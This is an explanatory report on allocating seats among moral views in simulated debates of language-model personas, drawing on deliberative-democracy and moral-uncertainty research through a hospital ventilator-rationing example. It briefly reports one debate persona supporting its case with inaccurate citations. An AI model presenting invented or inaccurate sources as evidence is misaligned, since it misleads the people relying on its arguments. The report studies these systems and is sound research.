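# Choosing which moral views get seats in a simulated ethical debate

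## How a simulated ethical debate is set up, and what a seat is

A simulated ethical debate is a discussion of a moral problem in which every speaker is a language model, the kind of text-generating system behind chatbots. Before the debate, someone assigns each speaker a moral view to argue for. One speaker may argue as a follower of Immanuel Kant, another as a Catholic bioethicist, and another on behalf of the patients. They exchange arguments for a few rounds and then usually vote. *Simulating Ethics* (Zohny, 2025) used a program named ADEPT to have six-member panels debate the rationing of ventilators.

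Before a debate can start, someone has to choose which views take part and how many speakers each gets. This choice is easy to overlook because the software runs equally well whatever they choose.

The *panel* is the set of agents in one debate, each a language model running under its own instructions. A *seat* is one agent's place on the panel, which normally comes with a turn to speak and one vote. The *persona* is the written instructions that set which view or person the model speaks for. The *base model* is the underlying language model. Designers often use the same one for every seat, as Zohny did, so a ten-seat panel can be one model answering under ten sets of instructions.

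### From dilemma to vote

A simulated debate starts with a written description of the dilemma, including whatever facts the panel will need and usually the options as well. Zohny gave the panels a one-paragraph scenario and four possible policies, and kept these fixed so that two debates would differ only in who took part. When the options are fixed, though, nobody can vote for an improvement. Zohny's personas kept proposing amendments to the four policies, some of them quite detailed, but could not vote for any of them.

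Leaving the question open causes a different problem. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) ran 1,000 debates in which agents had to draft a policy in ordinary prose. The agents agreed so readily that every debate ended at the earliest possible round. Lasting disagreement appeared only when the researchers had the agents divide a fixed budget among four priorities, so that more money for one meant less for the others. The wording of the task can therefore determine whether there is a debate at all, even before seats are chosen.

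The next step is to write the personas, which in Zohny's setup are structured files that people can read and edit. Each file gives the view's central principle, the questions its holder would typically ask, the criteria for a decision, a style of argument and a list of forbidden moves. The Kantian persona, for instance, must ask whether everyone could act on the principle behind a proposal without contradiction, and may not justify harm to one person by the overall benefit. The persona that judges by outcomes may not treat a right as a final reason unless consequences support it.

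The detail in an agent's instructions seems to matter. In *Ethics Training Agents*, Seo, Jang and colleagues (2026) built a discussion tool for engineering students and found that a bare instruction to adopt a duty-based perspective often produced vague or convoluted answers, so they gave the agents characters instead. The duty-based agent became a philosophy student who dwells on principles and worst cases, and the care ethics agent became a social-welfare student with volunteering experience. The team also listed three ideas that each persona should raise at every stage, and ran trial discussions to see whether it did. This check is sensible, but it only shows that a persona matches what its designers expected.

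In ADEPT, each agent then makes an opening statement and later a rebuttal. Before each turn, the program shows the agent the scenario, the options and the discussion so far. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) used six agents and three rounds, with every agent reading the full transcript and speaking once per round in random order. Anthis and colleagues also allowed each agent one message per round, to avoid the lopsided speaking time common in human groups. Other formats have no fixed number of rounds. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), two agents each give a verdict and up to two paragraphs of reasons, then continue to another round if their verdicts differ.

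Simulated debates differ most in how they end. ADEPT closes with a secret ballot, after which a neutral agent writes a one-page summary. Anthis and colleagues had a separate writer agent revise a draft policy after each round, and the last draft was the result. In the study by Seo and colleagues, a moderator agent picked out up to eight proposed solutions and presented them, and the students and agents never voted.

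What a seat gives a view depends on these rules. In ADEPT, it gives two speeches and a vote. Where a writer or moderator produces the result, a seat gives only speaking time, so a view with three seats has three chances to impress whoever drafts the ending. A designer could separate speeches from votes, giving a view one speaker and three votes, or the reverse. Most people who discuss seat numbers assume that each seat comes with both.

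### Five moral views, and three kinds of thing to represent

Five views will serve as examples.

Utilitarians hold that the right act or policy is the one that does the most good overall, counting everyone's happiness equally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The History of Utilitarianism* describes this as a form of consequentialism, the family of views in which an action's rightness depends wholly on its consequences. Kantian ethics is the best-known duty-based, or deontological, view. Kantians hold that people should act only on principles that everyone could follow, and should never treat a person merely as a means to something else.

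A virtue ethicist starts from character and asks what a person of good character and practical wisdom would do. A care ethicist starts from relationships and asks who is vulnerable, who depends on whom, and what would keep their trust. Religious natural law is the view that reason can find moral principles in human nature as God made it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Natural Law Tradition in Ethics* treats the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas as the tradition's central figure. In the Catholic version that Zohny wrote as a persona, every human life has dignity from conception to natural death, and nobody may directly intend the death of an innocent person.

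*Incoherent by Design?* (2026) uses lying to show some of the differences between moral views. A deontologist considers a lie wrong in itself. A utilitarian will accept one if the truth would do harm. A virtue ethicist tells the truth because honesty is part of being a good person, but may have to balance honesty against the virtue of protecting others.

These five are not all of the same kind, and panels often add another kind. Utilitarianism is a *theory*. It offers a general test of right action, and one can ask how likely it is to be correct. Catholic natural law contains a theory, but it also belongs to a *tradition*, with authoritative texts, institutions that settle disputes about them, and members whom a survey can count. An intensive-care nurse is a *stakeholder*, a person whom the decision affects or who has to carry it out. Being a nurse is not a moral view, so it has no probability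 of being correct. The nurse has interests and knowledge, and may also be a Catholic or a utilitarian, or have no settled moral theory.

Zohny's panels put a nurse and a disability-rights advocate beside a consequentialist and a virtue ethicist, each with one seat. This is a reasonable way to get a rich argument, but it makes the vote hard to interpret, because some panelists vote on the basis of a claim about what morality requires and others from the standpoint of a group with something at stake. It also limits how seats can be allocated. A designer can count nurses or believers, or estimate the probability that a theory is true, but none of these measures fits every seat on a mixed panel.

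### Three decisions

Anthis and colleagues note that anyone using such a system in earnest must choose how many agents take part and whom they represent. It helps to split this into three decisions: which views to list, how many seats to give each, and what to do with the views left out.

People tend to confuse which views get seats with how many seats each view gets. The panel in *OMIT the Action* (2026) has five personas, which stand for utilitarianism, Kantian ethics, virtue ethics, care ethics and contractualism (roughly, the view that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject). The researchers chose these views because philosophers discuss them widely and because they base moral judgment on contrasting grounds. They do not present the panel as a source of correct answers. Each view has one persona, so the five are treated equally, but none of them is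 religious. Changing the number of seats each of the five gets would not resolve a Catholic's objection to this, because natural law would still have no seat.

Designers often don't decide what to do with views that get no seat, so those views drop out of the debate. A designer can instead combine a missing view with the most similar seated one, ask a seated agent to raise the missing view's main objection, or at least publish a note of which views the panel lacked.

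### What people want the debates for

Much of the disagreement about seats comes from people wanting different things from the same machinery.

*Finding arguments* is the most modest aim. A hospital ethics committee considers each case with one mix of members and never learns what another mix would have noticed. A simulated panel can quickly be run again with different members by editing a file. Zohny hopes this will bring up objections a human committee might overlook, and in the Uehiro Oxford Institute's *Press Replay on Ethics* describes the system as a laboratory for moral reasoning rather than an oracle. The vote hardly matters for this purpose, because a good objection is worth having even if it loses nine to one. The arguments do need checking, since Zohny found that one persona had backed its case with inaccurate citations.

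*Forecasting a public's judgment* is more ambitious. The panel stands in for real people, in the hope of learning cheaply what they would think after discussing an issue. The evidence so far is discouraging. Jang and colleagues compared a simulation with a 2017 exercise in which a panel of South Korean citizens studied and discussed whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. The researchers built 498 agents from real respondents' survey records, gave them summaries of both sides' arguments, and had them debate in groups of six. Among the real citizens who chose a side, 59 per cent ended in favour of resuming. With each of the six language models tested, a majority of the agents ended up against. The comparison is not exact, because the real discussion was fuller, lasting three days and including experts and moderators. But the agents' opinions mostly failed to match the citizens' even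 before the discussion began. Jang and colleagues think that using simulated debates to find arguments is more promising, but acknowledge that they had no benchmark for testing this.

A simulated debate can help someone decide what to do under *moral uncertainty*, when they are unsure which moral views are right. In *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Newberry and Ord (2021) compare being unsure whether it will rain, and so what to wear, with being unsure whether eating meat is wrong, and so what to have for dinner. More facts may not settle the second doubt. They propose imagining that the theories you find plausible send delegates to a parliament, which negotiates and votes on what you should do. They intended this as an aid to one person's thinking, without software. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) suggests that an AI system could simulate such a parliament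 to guide its own conduct and avoid committing to one set of values. A panel of this sort succeeds if it helps someone act well while in doubt, even if most of the public would reject its conclusion.

The last aim is *legitimacy*, meaning that the people who live under a decision have reason to accept how it was made. In *Habermolt*, Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) raise the problem that all representation means decisions are made for people rather than by them. Their platform gives each user an agent that deliberates in the user's absence, and lets the user inspect and correct what it said. Anthis and colleagues have some evidence that people find a related arrangement fair. They asked 746 Americans to rate three procedures: taking part themselves in a discussion with AI agents, having an agent interview them and then speak for them, and giving their views to a single AI that decided alone.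 Being represented by an agent closed 82 per cent of the gap in perceived fairness between the single AI and taking part themselves.

That result may not carry over well to a panel of moral views. The participants were judging agents that spoke for them after an interview with them. A Kantian persona does not represent a particular person in this way, so nobody has the standing to withdraw it if it argues badly. *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026) raises the more general worry that citizens cannot easily retrace how a language model reached its output, which may undermine the legitimacy of a democratic decision when the stakes are high.

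### A running example

This report uses one invented case, with invented figures, to compare the rules for sharing out seats. A hospital is setting up a simulated panel with ten seats, and five views are candidates. The hospital knows each view's *population share*, the percentage of the people it serves who hold that view. The panel's designer has also written down a *credence* for each view, which is how probable the designer thinks it is that the view is correct, from 0 to 100 per cent. To keep the arithmetic simple, everyone in this population holds exactly one of the five views, and the designer is sure that one of the five is correct.

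| Moral view | Population share | Designer's credence |
|---|---|---|
| Natural law | 46% | 6% |
| Utilitarianism | 21% | 40% |
| Kantian ethics | 17% | 30% |
| Virtue ethics | 12% | 14% |
| Care ethics | 4% | 10% |

Natural law has more adherents than any other view on the list, though they make up less than half the population. The designer thinks it is the least likely of these views to be correct.

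## Drawing up the list: what counts as one view, and who decides

A seat rule can allocate seats only to the views on the list. Suppose the hospital's designer leaves natural law off because it looks more like a religion than an ethical theory, and then allocates seats by population share. The percentages still add up to 100, but they describe only the 54 per cent of the population who hold one of the other four views. Utilitarianism's share rises from 21 to 39 per cent without any change in people's views.

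The list can also affect which questions count as hard. *OMIT the Action* used five personas to select dilemmas on which ethical views clash, in order to test whether language models lean towards doing nothing. Each persona judged 657 dilemmas, each in two wordings. A dilemma was kept only if at least one persona favoured the same outcome under both wordings and another favoured the opposite outcome under both, which left 218. The filter worked for this purpose, as eight models showed the bias about 30 per cent of the time on these dilemmas, against 12 per cent on a sample of the rejected ones. But if all five personas agreed about a case and only a Catholic would have objected, the filter rejected it as uncontested. A hospital that used a small trial panel to decide which cases deserve a full debate would likewise miss cases that only someone with an unrepresented view would dispute.

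### The lists in current use

Most designers start from the same few academic theories. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) of Google DeepMind trained a model to argue moral dilemmas and gave it each dilemma under five frameworks: Kantian ethics, utilitarianism, virtue ethics, care ethics and social contract theory. They acknowledge that all five are Western and that the list omits non-Western and communal ethics. *OMIT the Action* uses an almost identical list.

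*MoReBench* (2025), a test of moral reasoning in language models, also has five theories, but it leaves out care ethics and includes two contract theories. These are contractualism, which is also on the *OMIT* panel, and David Gauthier's contractarianism, which holds that morality consists of the rules self-interested bargainers would agree to. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026) adopted the same five, noting that 53 experts in moral philosophy had written MoReBench's scoring guides. The experts' involvement is a good reason to trust the guides, but a much weaker reason to think that these are the right five theories. A list can gain authority simply because people keep reusing it.

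The longest list is in *Beyond Binary Moral Judgment* (Aijaz, Goel and colleagues, 2026), which divides ethics into fifteen sub-theories, five each under consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics. Divine command theory (right acts are those God commands) and the virtue ethics of Aquinas are the two religious entries. Confucian ethics is the only non-Western entry, so the list has no Buddhist, Hindu or African ethics. Aijaz and colleagues drew up the list with a domain expert, and they say that it is not exhaustive and that they could have selected any set of sub-theories. They wanted thirty cases per sub-theory from people's online accounts of their own dilemmas, but they could not find enough for some sub-theories and had a language model write the rest. Perhaps people don't think in these fifteen categories when they describe their own dilemmas.

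*Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (Giovannelli and Kent, 2026) describes a debate in which the user chooses the ethical system a judge agent uses to score the arguments. The choices are utilitarian, deontological, virtue, care, "none" and a "balanced" option that is in fact rule-utilitarian. The debaters differ in their theories of knowledge, not their ethics, and one of the twelve available debaters is a supernaturalist who treats faith and reason as complementary. A religious debater can therefore take part, but the user cannot choose a religious standard for the judge.

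Seo and colleagues included only three views in their tool for engineering students: care ethics, deontology and a pragmatic ethics that stresses what is feasible. They described these as complementary. The list does not include utilitarianism or virtue ethics.

The table counts the entries of each kind. With one seat per entry, these would also be the seats.

| List | Entries | Utilitarian | Contract theories | Care ethics | Religious |
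|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *OMIT the Action* | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| *MoReBench* | 5 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Aijaz and colleagues | 15 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Giovannelli and Kent | 5 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Seo and colleagues | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The utilitarian share ranges from zero to 40 per cent. Most of these researchers were building tests or training data, not choosing seats for a voting panel. But a hospital looking for a ready-made list would probably find one of these six, and five of them have no religious entry, so they leave out the view that 46 per cent of the hospital's population holds.

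### One view or several?

With one seat per view, utilitarianism holds one of the five seats in the hospital example. But utilitarians disagree with each other. Act utilitarians judge each act by its results, rule utilitarians follow the rules whose general acceptance would do the most good, and preference utilitarians count satisfied preferences instead of happiness. If the designer lists these separately, utilitarians hold three of seven seats, or 43 per cent, and need only one ally for a majority. Every other view drops from 20 per cent to 14. This is the *splitting problem*, in which a view's number of seats depends on whether the designer lists it as one view or several. A Catholic could reply by naming three schools of natural law, and then natural law and utilitarianism would each hold three of nine seats.

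Whether the longer list is a distortion depends on the case. An act utilitarian might take a ventilator from one patient to give it to another with better chances, while a rule utilitarian would object that nobody would trust a hospital that did this. Calling them one view is odd if they would vote against each other. But all three kinds of utilitarian would probably largely agree about whether to buy more ventilators.

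Even under a proportional rule, splitting a view into several versions can change how many seats it gets, because its total share stays the same but seats are rounded to whole numbers. Suppose the designer gives each view the whole seats in its share and then gives the leftover seats to the views with the largest fractions. By population share, utilitarianism is due 2.1 of the ten seats and gets two. If it is split into three versions with 7 per cent each, each version is due 0.7 of a seat and gets one. Utilitarians then have three seats, and natural law falls from five to four. By credence, the same split reduces utilitarians from four seats to three, because their 40 per cent gives them exactly four seats, but three versions with 13.3 per cent each get only one apiece.

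Philosophers found the same difficulty with My Favourite Theory, the rule that a person should act on whichever moral theory they find most probable. Newberry and Ord imagine someone who is 90 per cent sure that some form of utilitarianism is right and gives the other 10 per cent to egoism, the view that everyone should pursue their own interests. This person finds ten varieties of utilitarianism equally plausible, so each gets 9 per cent and egoism becomes the favourite. The rule can therefore require an act that the person is 90 per cent sure is wrong, even when they are 90 per cent sure that another available act is permissible. Splitting utilitarianism makes it lose under this rule, but would give it ten of the eleven seats in a debate with one seat per view.

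Splitting one theory into two can be enough to reverse the verdict of My Favourite Theory, the rule that one should act on the theory one has most credence in. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) describe Sophie, who must decide whether to kill one person to save ten. She has 60 per cent credence in a utilitarian theory that favours the killing and 40 per cent in a theory that forbids it, so the rule implies that she should kill. Then she learns that her utilitarian theory is really two slightly different theories, and gives each 30 per cent. The same rule now implies that she should not kill, although both utilitarian theories still favour it.

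Rescuing the rule requires a way to tell when two theories are really one. Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman, who defended a version of My Favourite Theory in 2014, proposed counting two theories as versions of the same theory if and only if you are certain you will never face a situation in which they require different actions. This at least makes the counting less arbitrary, because your own beliefs determine the result.

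MacAskill and colleagues object that the test divides views much too finely. In their example, Tracy is nearly certain of prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. She doesn't know exactly how much more, so she splits 98 per cent of her credence equally among 98 versions that disagree only in some very rare cases, and gives the other 2 per cent to utilitarianism. She must choose between a larger total benefit, shared unequally, and a slightly smaller one, shared equally. Every prioritarian version favours the equal shares. But because the versions sometimes disagree, under the test they count as 98 separate theories with 1 per cent each, so utilitarianism is her favourite and she has to choose the unequal distribution.

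Gustafsson has replied in unpublished work. He thinks the objection assumes that a conscientious person would never do what is almost certainly wrong when something almost certainly right is available. He argues that people who follow this principle can end up with a series of choices worse than another open to them. MacAskill and colleagues deny assuming this, since their own theory weighs how much is at stake as well as how probable each view is, and so conflicts with the principle. Their denial seems fair. Gustafsson and Torpman hold that nobody can compare stakes across theories, so they can't say that the choice matters more on the utilitarian view than on the prioritarian ones, and it is hard to see what else could outweigh a 98 per cent probability.

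Gustafsson and Torpman's test would fail in the opposite direction if a designer used it to give each view one seat. Tracy's panel would have 98 prioritarians and one utilitarian. Any theory with an adjustable number could take most of the seats in this way, because each value of the number would count as a separate view.

A more promising approach counts support for each *option* instead of each theory. Newberry and Ord discuss one such rule, My Favourite Option, under which you do whatever is most likely to be permissible. If the ten utilitarian variants all recommend the same act, their 90 per cent adds up again, however many variants there are. A separate weakness of the rule is that it ignores how serious a wrong would be.

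A panel designer could have each candidate persona rank the options privately before assigning seats, then merge personas with the same ranking. This takes little work, though the designer would have to repeat it for each dilemma. It would also merge a Kantian with a Catholic whenever their rankings matched, despite their quite different reasons. That may be acceptable if the vote is what matters, but if the hospital wants arguments, it would lose one of theirs.

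### Clones

Voting theorists have studied a similar problem. They call two candidates *clones* if every voter ranks them next to each other. A voting rule has *independence of clones* if adding or removing a clone never changes the chances of winning for candidates who are not clones.

Under the most familiar rule, where each voter names one option and the option with the most votes wins, listing two versions of the same policy can change the winner. If six members of a ten-seat panel want ventilators to go to the patients most likely to survive, and four want a lottery, the survival policy wins. But suppose the ballot lists two versions of the survival policy, which differ only in the medical score they use. If the six split three and three, the lottery wins with four votes.

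Other rules have the opposite problem, because clones help an option win. Under the Borda rule, an option gets a point from each voter for every option that voter ranks below it. Suppose this time that six members prefer the lottery and four prefer survival, so the lottery wins six to four. Now add a second survival policy that everyone thinks is slightly worse than the first. The lottery gets two points from each of its six supporters, for a total of 12. The original survival policy gets one point from each of those six and two from each of the other four, so it wins with 14. This matters here because MacAskill and colleagues recommend the Borda rule as the default for combining moral theories that provide only a ranking of options, with no measure of how much better one is than another.

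Some voting rules, such as the Schulze method and ranked pairs, are independent of clones. Both work from head-to-head contests between options. Independence of clones protects against duplicate options on the ballot, so adopting one of these rules would not solve a panel's splitting problem, which comes from duplicate voters. In an ordinary election, duplicate voters ought to count because they are separate citizens.

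MacAskill and colleagues want extra voters to help their own side, or at least not to hurt it. They borrow the Twin Condition, which says that if a voter joins with the same preferences as an existing one, the result must not get worse by those preferences. The Schulze method and ranked pairs both violate it. In one of their examples, a military commander has to choose between four tactics and divides her credence among five moral views. If we treat these views as a panel, it starts with 16 delegates, one of whom represents a view that ranks tactic D above tactic B. D wins at first, but if that view gets four more delegates and nothing else changes, B wins. A designer who picked one of these rules to guard against clones could therefore harm a view by giving it more seats.

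No voting rule can determine whether three utilitarian personas are three parties or one. The designer has to decide this beforehand, perhaps by fixing the weight of a whole family of views and making its members share it, so that the three utilitarians would have a third of a vote each. But someone still has to decide what the families are. Care ethics would get about 7 per cent of the weight (one fifth of one third) under Aijaz and colleagues' grouping, which puts it inside virtue ethics, but 20 per cent under the one in *OMIT the Action*, where it stands alone.

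### Finding out which views people hold

All the lists so far begin with philosophical theories. One could instead start by asking the people who have to live with the decision how they see it. In *Discursive Representation* (2008), the political scientists Dryzek and Niemeyer propose an assembly whose members represent *discourses* instead of voters. A discourse is a shared way of understanding an issue, with its own assumptions, categories and judgements. Organisers would need to know which discourses exist, and the most systematic method that Dryzek and Niemeyer describe for finding out is *Q methodology*, which has five steps.

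1. Researchers collect several hundred statements about the issue, from discussion groups, letters to newspapers, phone-in programmes, speeches and blogs.
2. They choose 35 to 60 of these. To keep the selection balanced, they can take some from each of five categories: what exists, who is able to act, what motives people have, how people relate to each other, and which metaphors they use. In a British study of local sustainability, one of the statements about who can act was that we all have to take responsibility for environmental problems.
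3. Participants sort the statements from the ones they most agree with to the ones they most disagree with.
4. Researchers run a factor analysis on the rankings. This is a statistical technique for summarising many correlated things as a few underlying ones. Here it groups people who sorted the statements in similar ways, and each group's typical ranking describes one discourse.
5. They calculate each participant's *loading* on each discourse, which is the correlation between that person's ranking and the typical one. The people with the highest loadings are candidates to represent it.

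Q researchers often work with few participants, but Dryzek and Niemeyer suggest that several hundred, chosen at random, might be needed when the aim is also to find good representatives.

Their example is a study of Russian political opinion in the late 1990s, which found three discourses. People who held the first, chastened democracy, still believed in democracy despite the disasters of the time. Those who held the second, reactionary antiliberalism, regretted the end of the Soviet Union and opposed what followed it. Those who held the third, authoritarian development, rejected both the Soviet past and the present, and hoped a disciplined autocracy would bring a better economic future. Each person was scored on each discourse, with 100 meaning perfect agreement. A public relations manager who called herself a liberal scored highest on chastened democracy, at 70. A teacher who described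 himself as a Russian nationalist scored highest on reactionary antiliberalism, at 59. A student who said she was a nonpartisan atheist and a construction worker who claimed not to care about politics tied for the highest score on authoritarian development, at 60.

The tie shows why the method is useful, because someone choosing a panel by age, education and occupation would probably not have guessed that the student and the construction worker could speak for the same outlook. The labels also fit people loosely. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two rankings have in common. With a loading of 60, even the best representative of authoritarian development therefore shared only 36 per cent of the variation with that view.

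Dryzek and Niemeyer admit that choosing the highest loaders can look like selecting for extremism, since most people draw on several discourses. They tentatively suggest that strong partisans are better at generating ideas, and that people who load on more than one discourse are better at reaching a verdict. Designers of simulated panels have mostly written partisan characters.

For a simulated panel, the hospital could skip the search for representatives and write each persona from a discourse's typical ranking. These personas might not look much like the five views in the running example. Catholics and Kantians might share a discourse about never abandoning a patient, and another discourse might centre on waiting one's turn, which is not a standard moral theory. Q methodology would not show how many people hold each discourse, so a hospital that wanted to assign seats by population share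 would also need a survey.

Dryzek and Niemeyer compare Q methodology with three other ways of mapping views. *In-depth interviews* suit outlooks that people have not yet fully put into words. The political scientist Jennifer Hochschild interviewed 28 rich and poor Americans about who should get what, and found six kinds of rule. People applied these rules differently to different issues, and not always consistently. But interviews are slow, and a study of 28 people can easily miss an uncommon view.

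*Surveys* are cheap and can reach far more people, but they only cover what their designers thought to ask about, so they can miss a marginal view however many people answer. They can also make agreement look deeper than it is. One American project that combined surveys with interviews found an environmental outlook that nearly everyone seemed to share, including groups the researchers had picked for their hostility to environmentalism. The interviews showed that for some people, concern about jobs and social justice, or cynicism about how others used environmental values, overrode that outlook.

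*Historical enumeration* means listing the discourses that scholars have already identified in an area. One such list for American environmental politics has seven environmental discourses, from wildlife management to ecofeminism, and an opposing one that a historian of the movement calls manifest destiny. The method requires no fieldwork, and Dryzek and Niemeyer recommend it when interviews cost too much or the population is widely scattered. It will probably miss views whose holders left few writings or organisations behind. AI researchers use a similar method when they list ethical theories, but they draw on the philosophy curriculum instead of political history.

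If money allows, combining methods helps, because one may pick up a discourse that another missed. It helps less when two methods divide the same opinions differently. The splitting problem then returns, since a researcher using factor analysis has some discretion over whether to keep three discourses or four, and that choice changes the number of seats.

### Who may draw the list

The designer usually draws up the list alone. This does little harm when the aim is to find arguments, because a designer who notices a gap can add a persona and run the debate again. Working alone is harder to defend if the hospital wants patients to accept the outcome. The designer in the running example thinks natural law is the least likely of the five views to be correct, and that opinion could easily influence whether the designer lists it or gives utilitarianism three entries.

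Experts know of views the designer has never heard of, and can tell when a persona misrepresents one. But philosophers will tend to suggest the theories that philosophers teach. Consulting more philosophers may not help much if they all studied the same books.

The people affected can best judge whether the list includes them. But if each view gets one seat, every group has a reason to register as several groups. Someone would have to decide which of these were genuine, and it would probably be the designer or an expert again.

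Dryzek and Niemeyer worry that their own proposal would empower an "unaccountable social scientific elite", because representatives normally get their authority from the people they represent, and here a statistical procedure picks them. They also point out, reasonably, that citizen panels already depend on social science. Random selection makes little sense to many people who have not studied it, and organisers who balance a panel by age and income rely on a theory about which characteristics matter.

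Dryzek and Niemeyer suggest several safeguards. Researchers should use only statements that appear in ordinary political language, cover as much of what people say as possible, and leave themselves little room for interpretation. They should write a short, plain description of each discourse and ask the people who load highly on it whether it describes them. Those people could then choose their own representative. Citizens could also help select the statements and interpret the results, with the researchers as technical advisers. Finally, the researchers could answer questions at a public hearing. The chosen representatives should not run it, because they would be judging the procedure that chose them. Dryzek and Niemeyer would draw the questioners from the larger pool of participants and also invite comments from the wider public.

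Most of this carries over to a simulated panel, except that a persona can't usefully confirm that its description is accurate, since the model will play whatever the designer wrote. The hospital would have to check the natural-law persona with actual Catholics, ideally before the debate.

People who hold a view could also read the transcript afterwards. Dryzek and Niemeyer allow representatives to change their minds, but only if they can justify the change in terms that make sense within the discourse they speak for. Their example of a failure is an environmentalist who stops talking about the intrinsic value of nature and starts talking about its economic benefits. A natural-law persona would fail in the same way if it ended up supporting a rationing policy purely because it saved the most years of life, and a Catholic reader could point to the speech where this happened.

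## Equal seats for every view

The simplest way to fill a panel is to give every view on the list the same number of seats. In the hospital example, each of the five views gets two of the ten seats. The hospital doesn't need a survey, and once natural law is on the list, the designer's low opinion of it doesn't affect how many seats it gets. But the rule ties the size of the panel to the length of the list, since a sixth view would mean adding two seats or cutting every view to one.

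Convenience is a weak reason to give a view held by 4 per cent of people as many seats as one held by 46 per cent. Dryzek and Niemeyer give a better one in arguing for an assembly of discourses, or "Chamber of Discourses".

### The argument for a Chamber of Discourses

In its simplest form, the chamber would be a small group that meets about one issue, with someone to speak for every relevant discourse. On crime, for example, Dryzek and Niemeyer count at least four discourses. One explains crime by the psychology of criminals and favours retribution. Another treats crime as a rational choice and favours deterrence. A third explains crime by social causes and favours tackling them through social policy, and a fourth treats offenders as people who have lost their place in society and favours restorative justice. A chamber on sentencing would seat all four, regardless of how many voters each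 one has.

Their main argument has four steps.

1. Decisions improve when people can criticise a proposal from many directions, both before and after it takes effect.
2. For this purpose, each vantage point has to be present. It doesn't matter how many people share it.
3. Seats in proportion to numbers can do harm. If most of the population leans one way, so will the room, and a group that leans one way tends to talk itself further in that direction.
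4. Every relevant discourse should therefore be in the room, however few people hold it, and the discourses that oppose the majority should be well represented from the start.

If presence is what counts, a view may deserve a seat even when nobody holds it. Dryzek and Niemeyer cite as a precedent the devil's advocate, an official the Catholic Church used to appoint to argue against each candidate for sainthood. They add in a footnote that saints proliferated after Pope John Paul II abolished the office. A human devil's advocate is at a disadvantage because everyone knows the speaker doesn't mean it. The same is true of every speaker on a simulated panel, so a devil's advocate there would be at no disadvantage. The hospital could add a persona whose only job is to attack whichever policy is ahead.

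Dryzek and Niemeyer also doubt that counting people measures support for a view. They draw on discursive psychology, which holds that most people think within several discourses at once. Their example is a government employee who prefers one party on moral grounds but votes for another, fearing that the first would cut budgets and eliminate the employee's job. The vote reflects only that fear, whereas a chamber could also represent the moral preference.

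The hospital's population shares have the same weakness, because the running example assigns each person exactly one view. A real Catholic nurse may reason like a care ethicist for most of a shift. A survey that allowed only one answer could put care ethics at 4 per cent even if half the population draws on it. This is a good reason not to trust the figures, although a better survey would let people name several views.

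### Does a lopsided panel drift?

*Deliberative Trouble?* (Sunstein, 2000) brings together the research behind the claim about drift. *Group polarisation* means that after discussion, the members of a group tend to hold a more extreme version of the view they already leaned towards. Suppose six people rate nuclear power from −5 (strongly opposed) to +5 (strongly in favour), and one starts at +1, four at +2 and one at +3. Sunstein predicts that they will end up at +3, whereas simply averaging their opinions would leave them at +2. In the experiment that started this research, James Stoner asked thirteen groups about decisions involving risk, and twelve of them became more willing to take risks after talking.

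Sunstein gives two main explanations for why like-minded groups become more extreme. People adjust their positions to look good to the others and to themselves. They also draw on a *limited argument pool*. A group that leans towards nuclear power will mostly come up with arguments in its favour, so its members keep hearing reasons to support it more strongly. The second explanation is easier to apply to language models, because they have no reputation to protect, though they may still imitate people who do.

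The other members of a group can matter a lot to how someone votes, even in court. Chicago Booth's *Polarization* describes American appeals panels of three judges. In many areas of law, the best predictor of a judge's vote in an ideologically contested case is which party's president appointed the other two judges. This predicts the vote better than which party's president appointed that judge.

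Balance can reverse the effect. In one study that Sunstein describes, groups of six, with three people from each of two opposed extremes, moved towards the middle after discussion. Another study of opposed subgroups found that they moved most on obscure facts, such as how far below sea level the town of Sodom lies, and least on familiar public controversies such as capital punishment. The movement is also weaker when people have fixed positions and know that the others belong to a rival group. Equal seats probably won't bring a panel of moral personas together, since its members have written commitments and labels, and often argue about familiar questions. But Dryzek and Niemeyer need only that the panel doesn't shift to one side, so a panel that never moves would still meet their requirement.

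A bigger difficulty is that equal seats for each view don't put equal numbers on each side of a question. Suppose the hospital asks whether staff may tell a comforting lie to a patient with dementia who keeps asking for her dead husband. The Kantian and natural-law personas object to lying, and the other three views would allow it. With two seats each, the panel starts six to four in favour of the lie. With seats by population share, it would start seven to three against. Equal seats reverse the lean and make it smaller, but don't remove it, and Sunstein reports that mixed groups polarise too if they start with a lean. To get five against five, the designer would have to choose members by their position on each question.

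There is also evidence that lopsided groups need not drift. In *Deliberative Distortions?*, Luskin, Sood and colleagues studied 21 Deliberative Polls, in which ordinary citizens receive information and arguments on policy issues and then discuss them in small groups. They scored attitudes from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as neutral, and measured how far each group's average moved towards the end of the scale it had started nearer to. A move from 0.6 to 0.7 would score +0.1, and a move from 0.6 to 0.5 would score −0.1. Across 2,601 combinations of group and issue, they found no routine or strong polarisation and, if anything, a faint movement towards the middle.

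Sunstein had already noticed that these events did not systematically polarise participants, and he credited the setting, in which participants receive materials with claims on each issue. This fits the argument-pool explanation, because a briefing can supply arguments that the group would not have thought of. A good briefing might therefore substitute for equal seats. A hospital could give a lopsided panel one that sets out the case for every view, and perhaps avoid most of the drift.

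Without the claim about drift, Dryzek and Niemeyer's argument supports giving every view at least one seat, but not giving every view the same number. If a vantage point only has to be present, natural law could have six seats while the other four views had one each.

Dryzek and Niemeyer also cite experiments by Kimberlee Weaver and colleagues, which found that a message's influence in a group depends more on how often people hear it than on how many different people say it. They take this as a further reason not to seat views in proportion to their following. The finding supports equality more directly on a simulated panel, where each seat normally gets the same number of turns, so a view with six seats can be repeated six times as often as a view with one. If repetition persuades, and the designer wants arguments to win on their merits, each view should get about the same time to speak.

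### How many speakers a view needs

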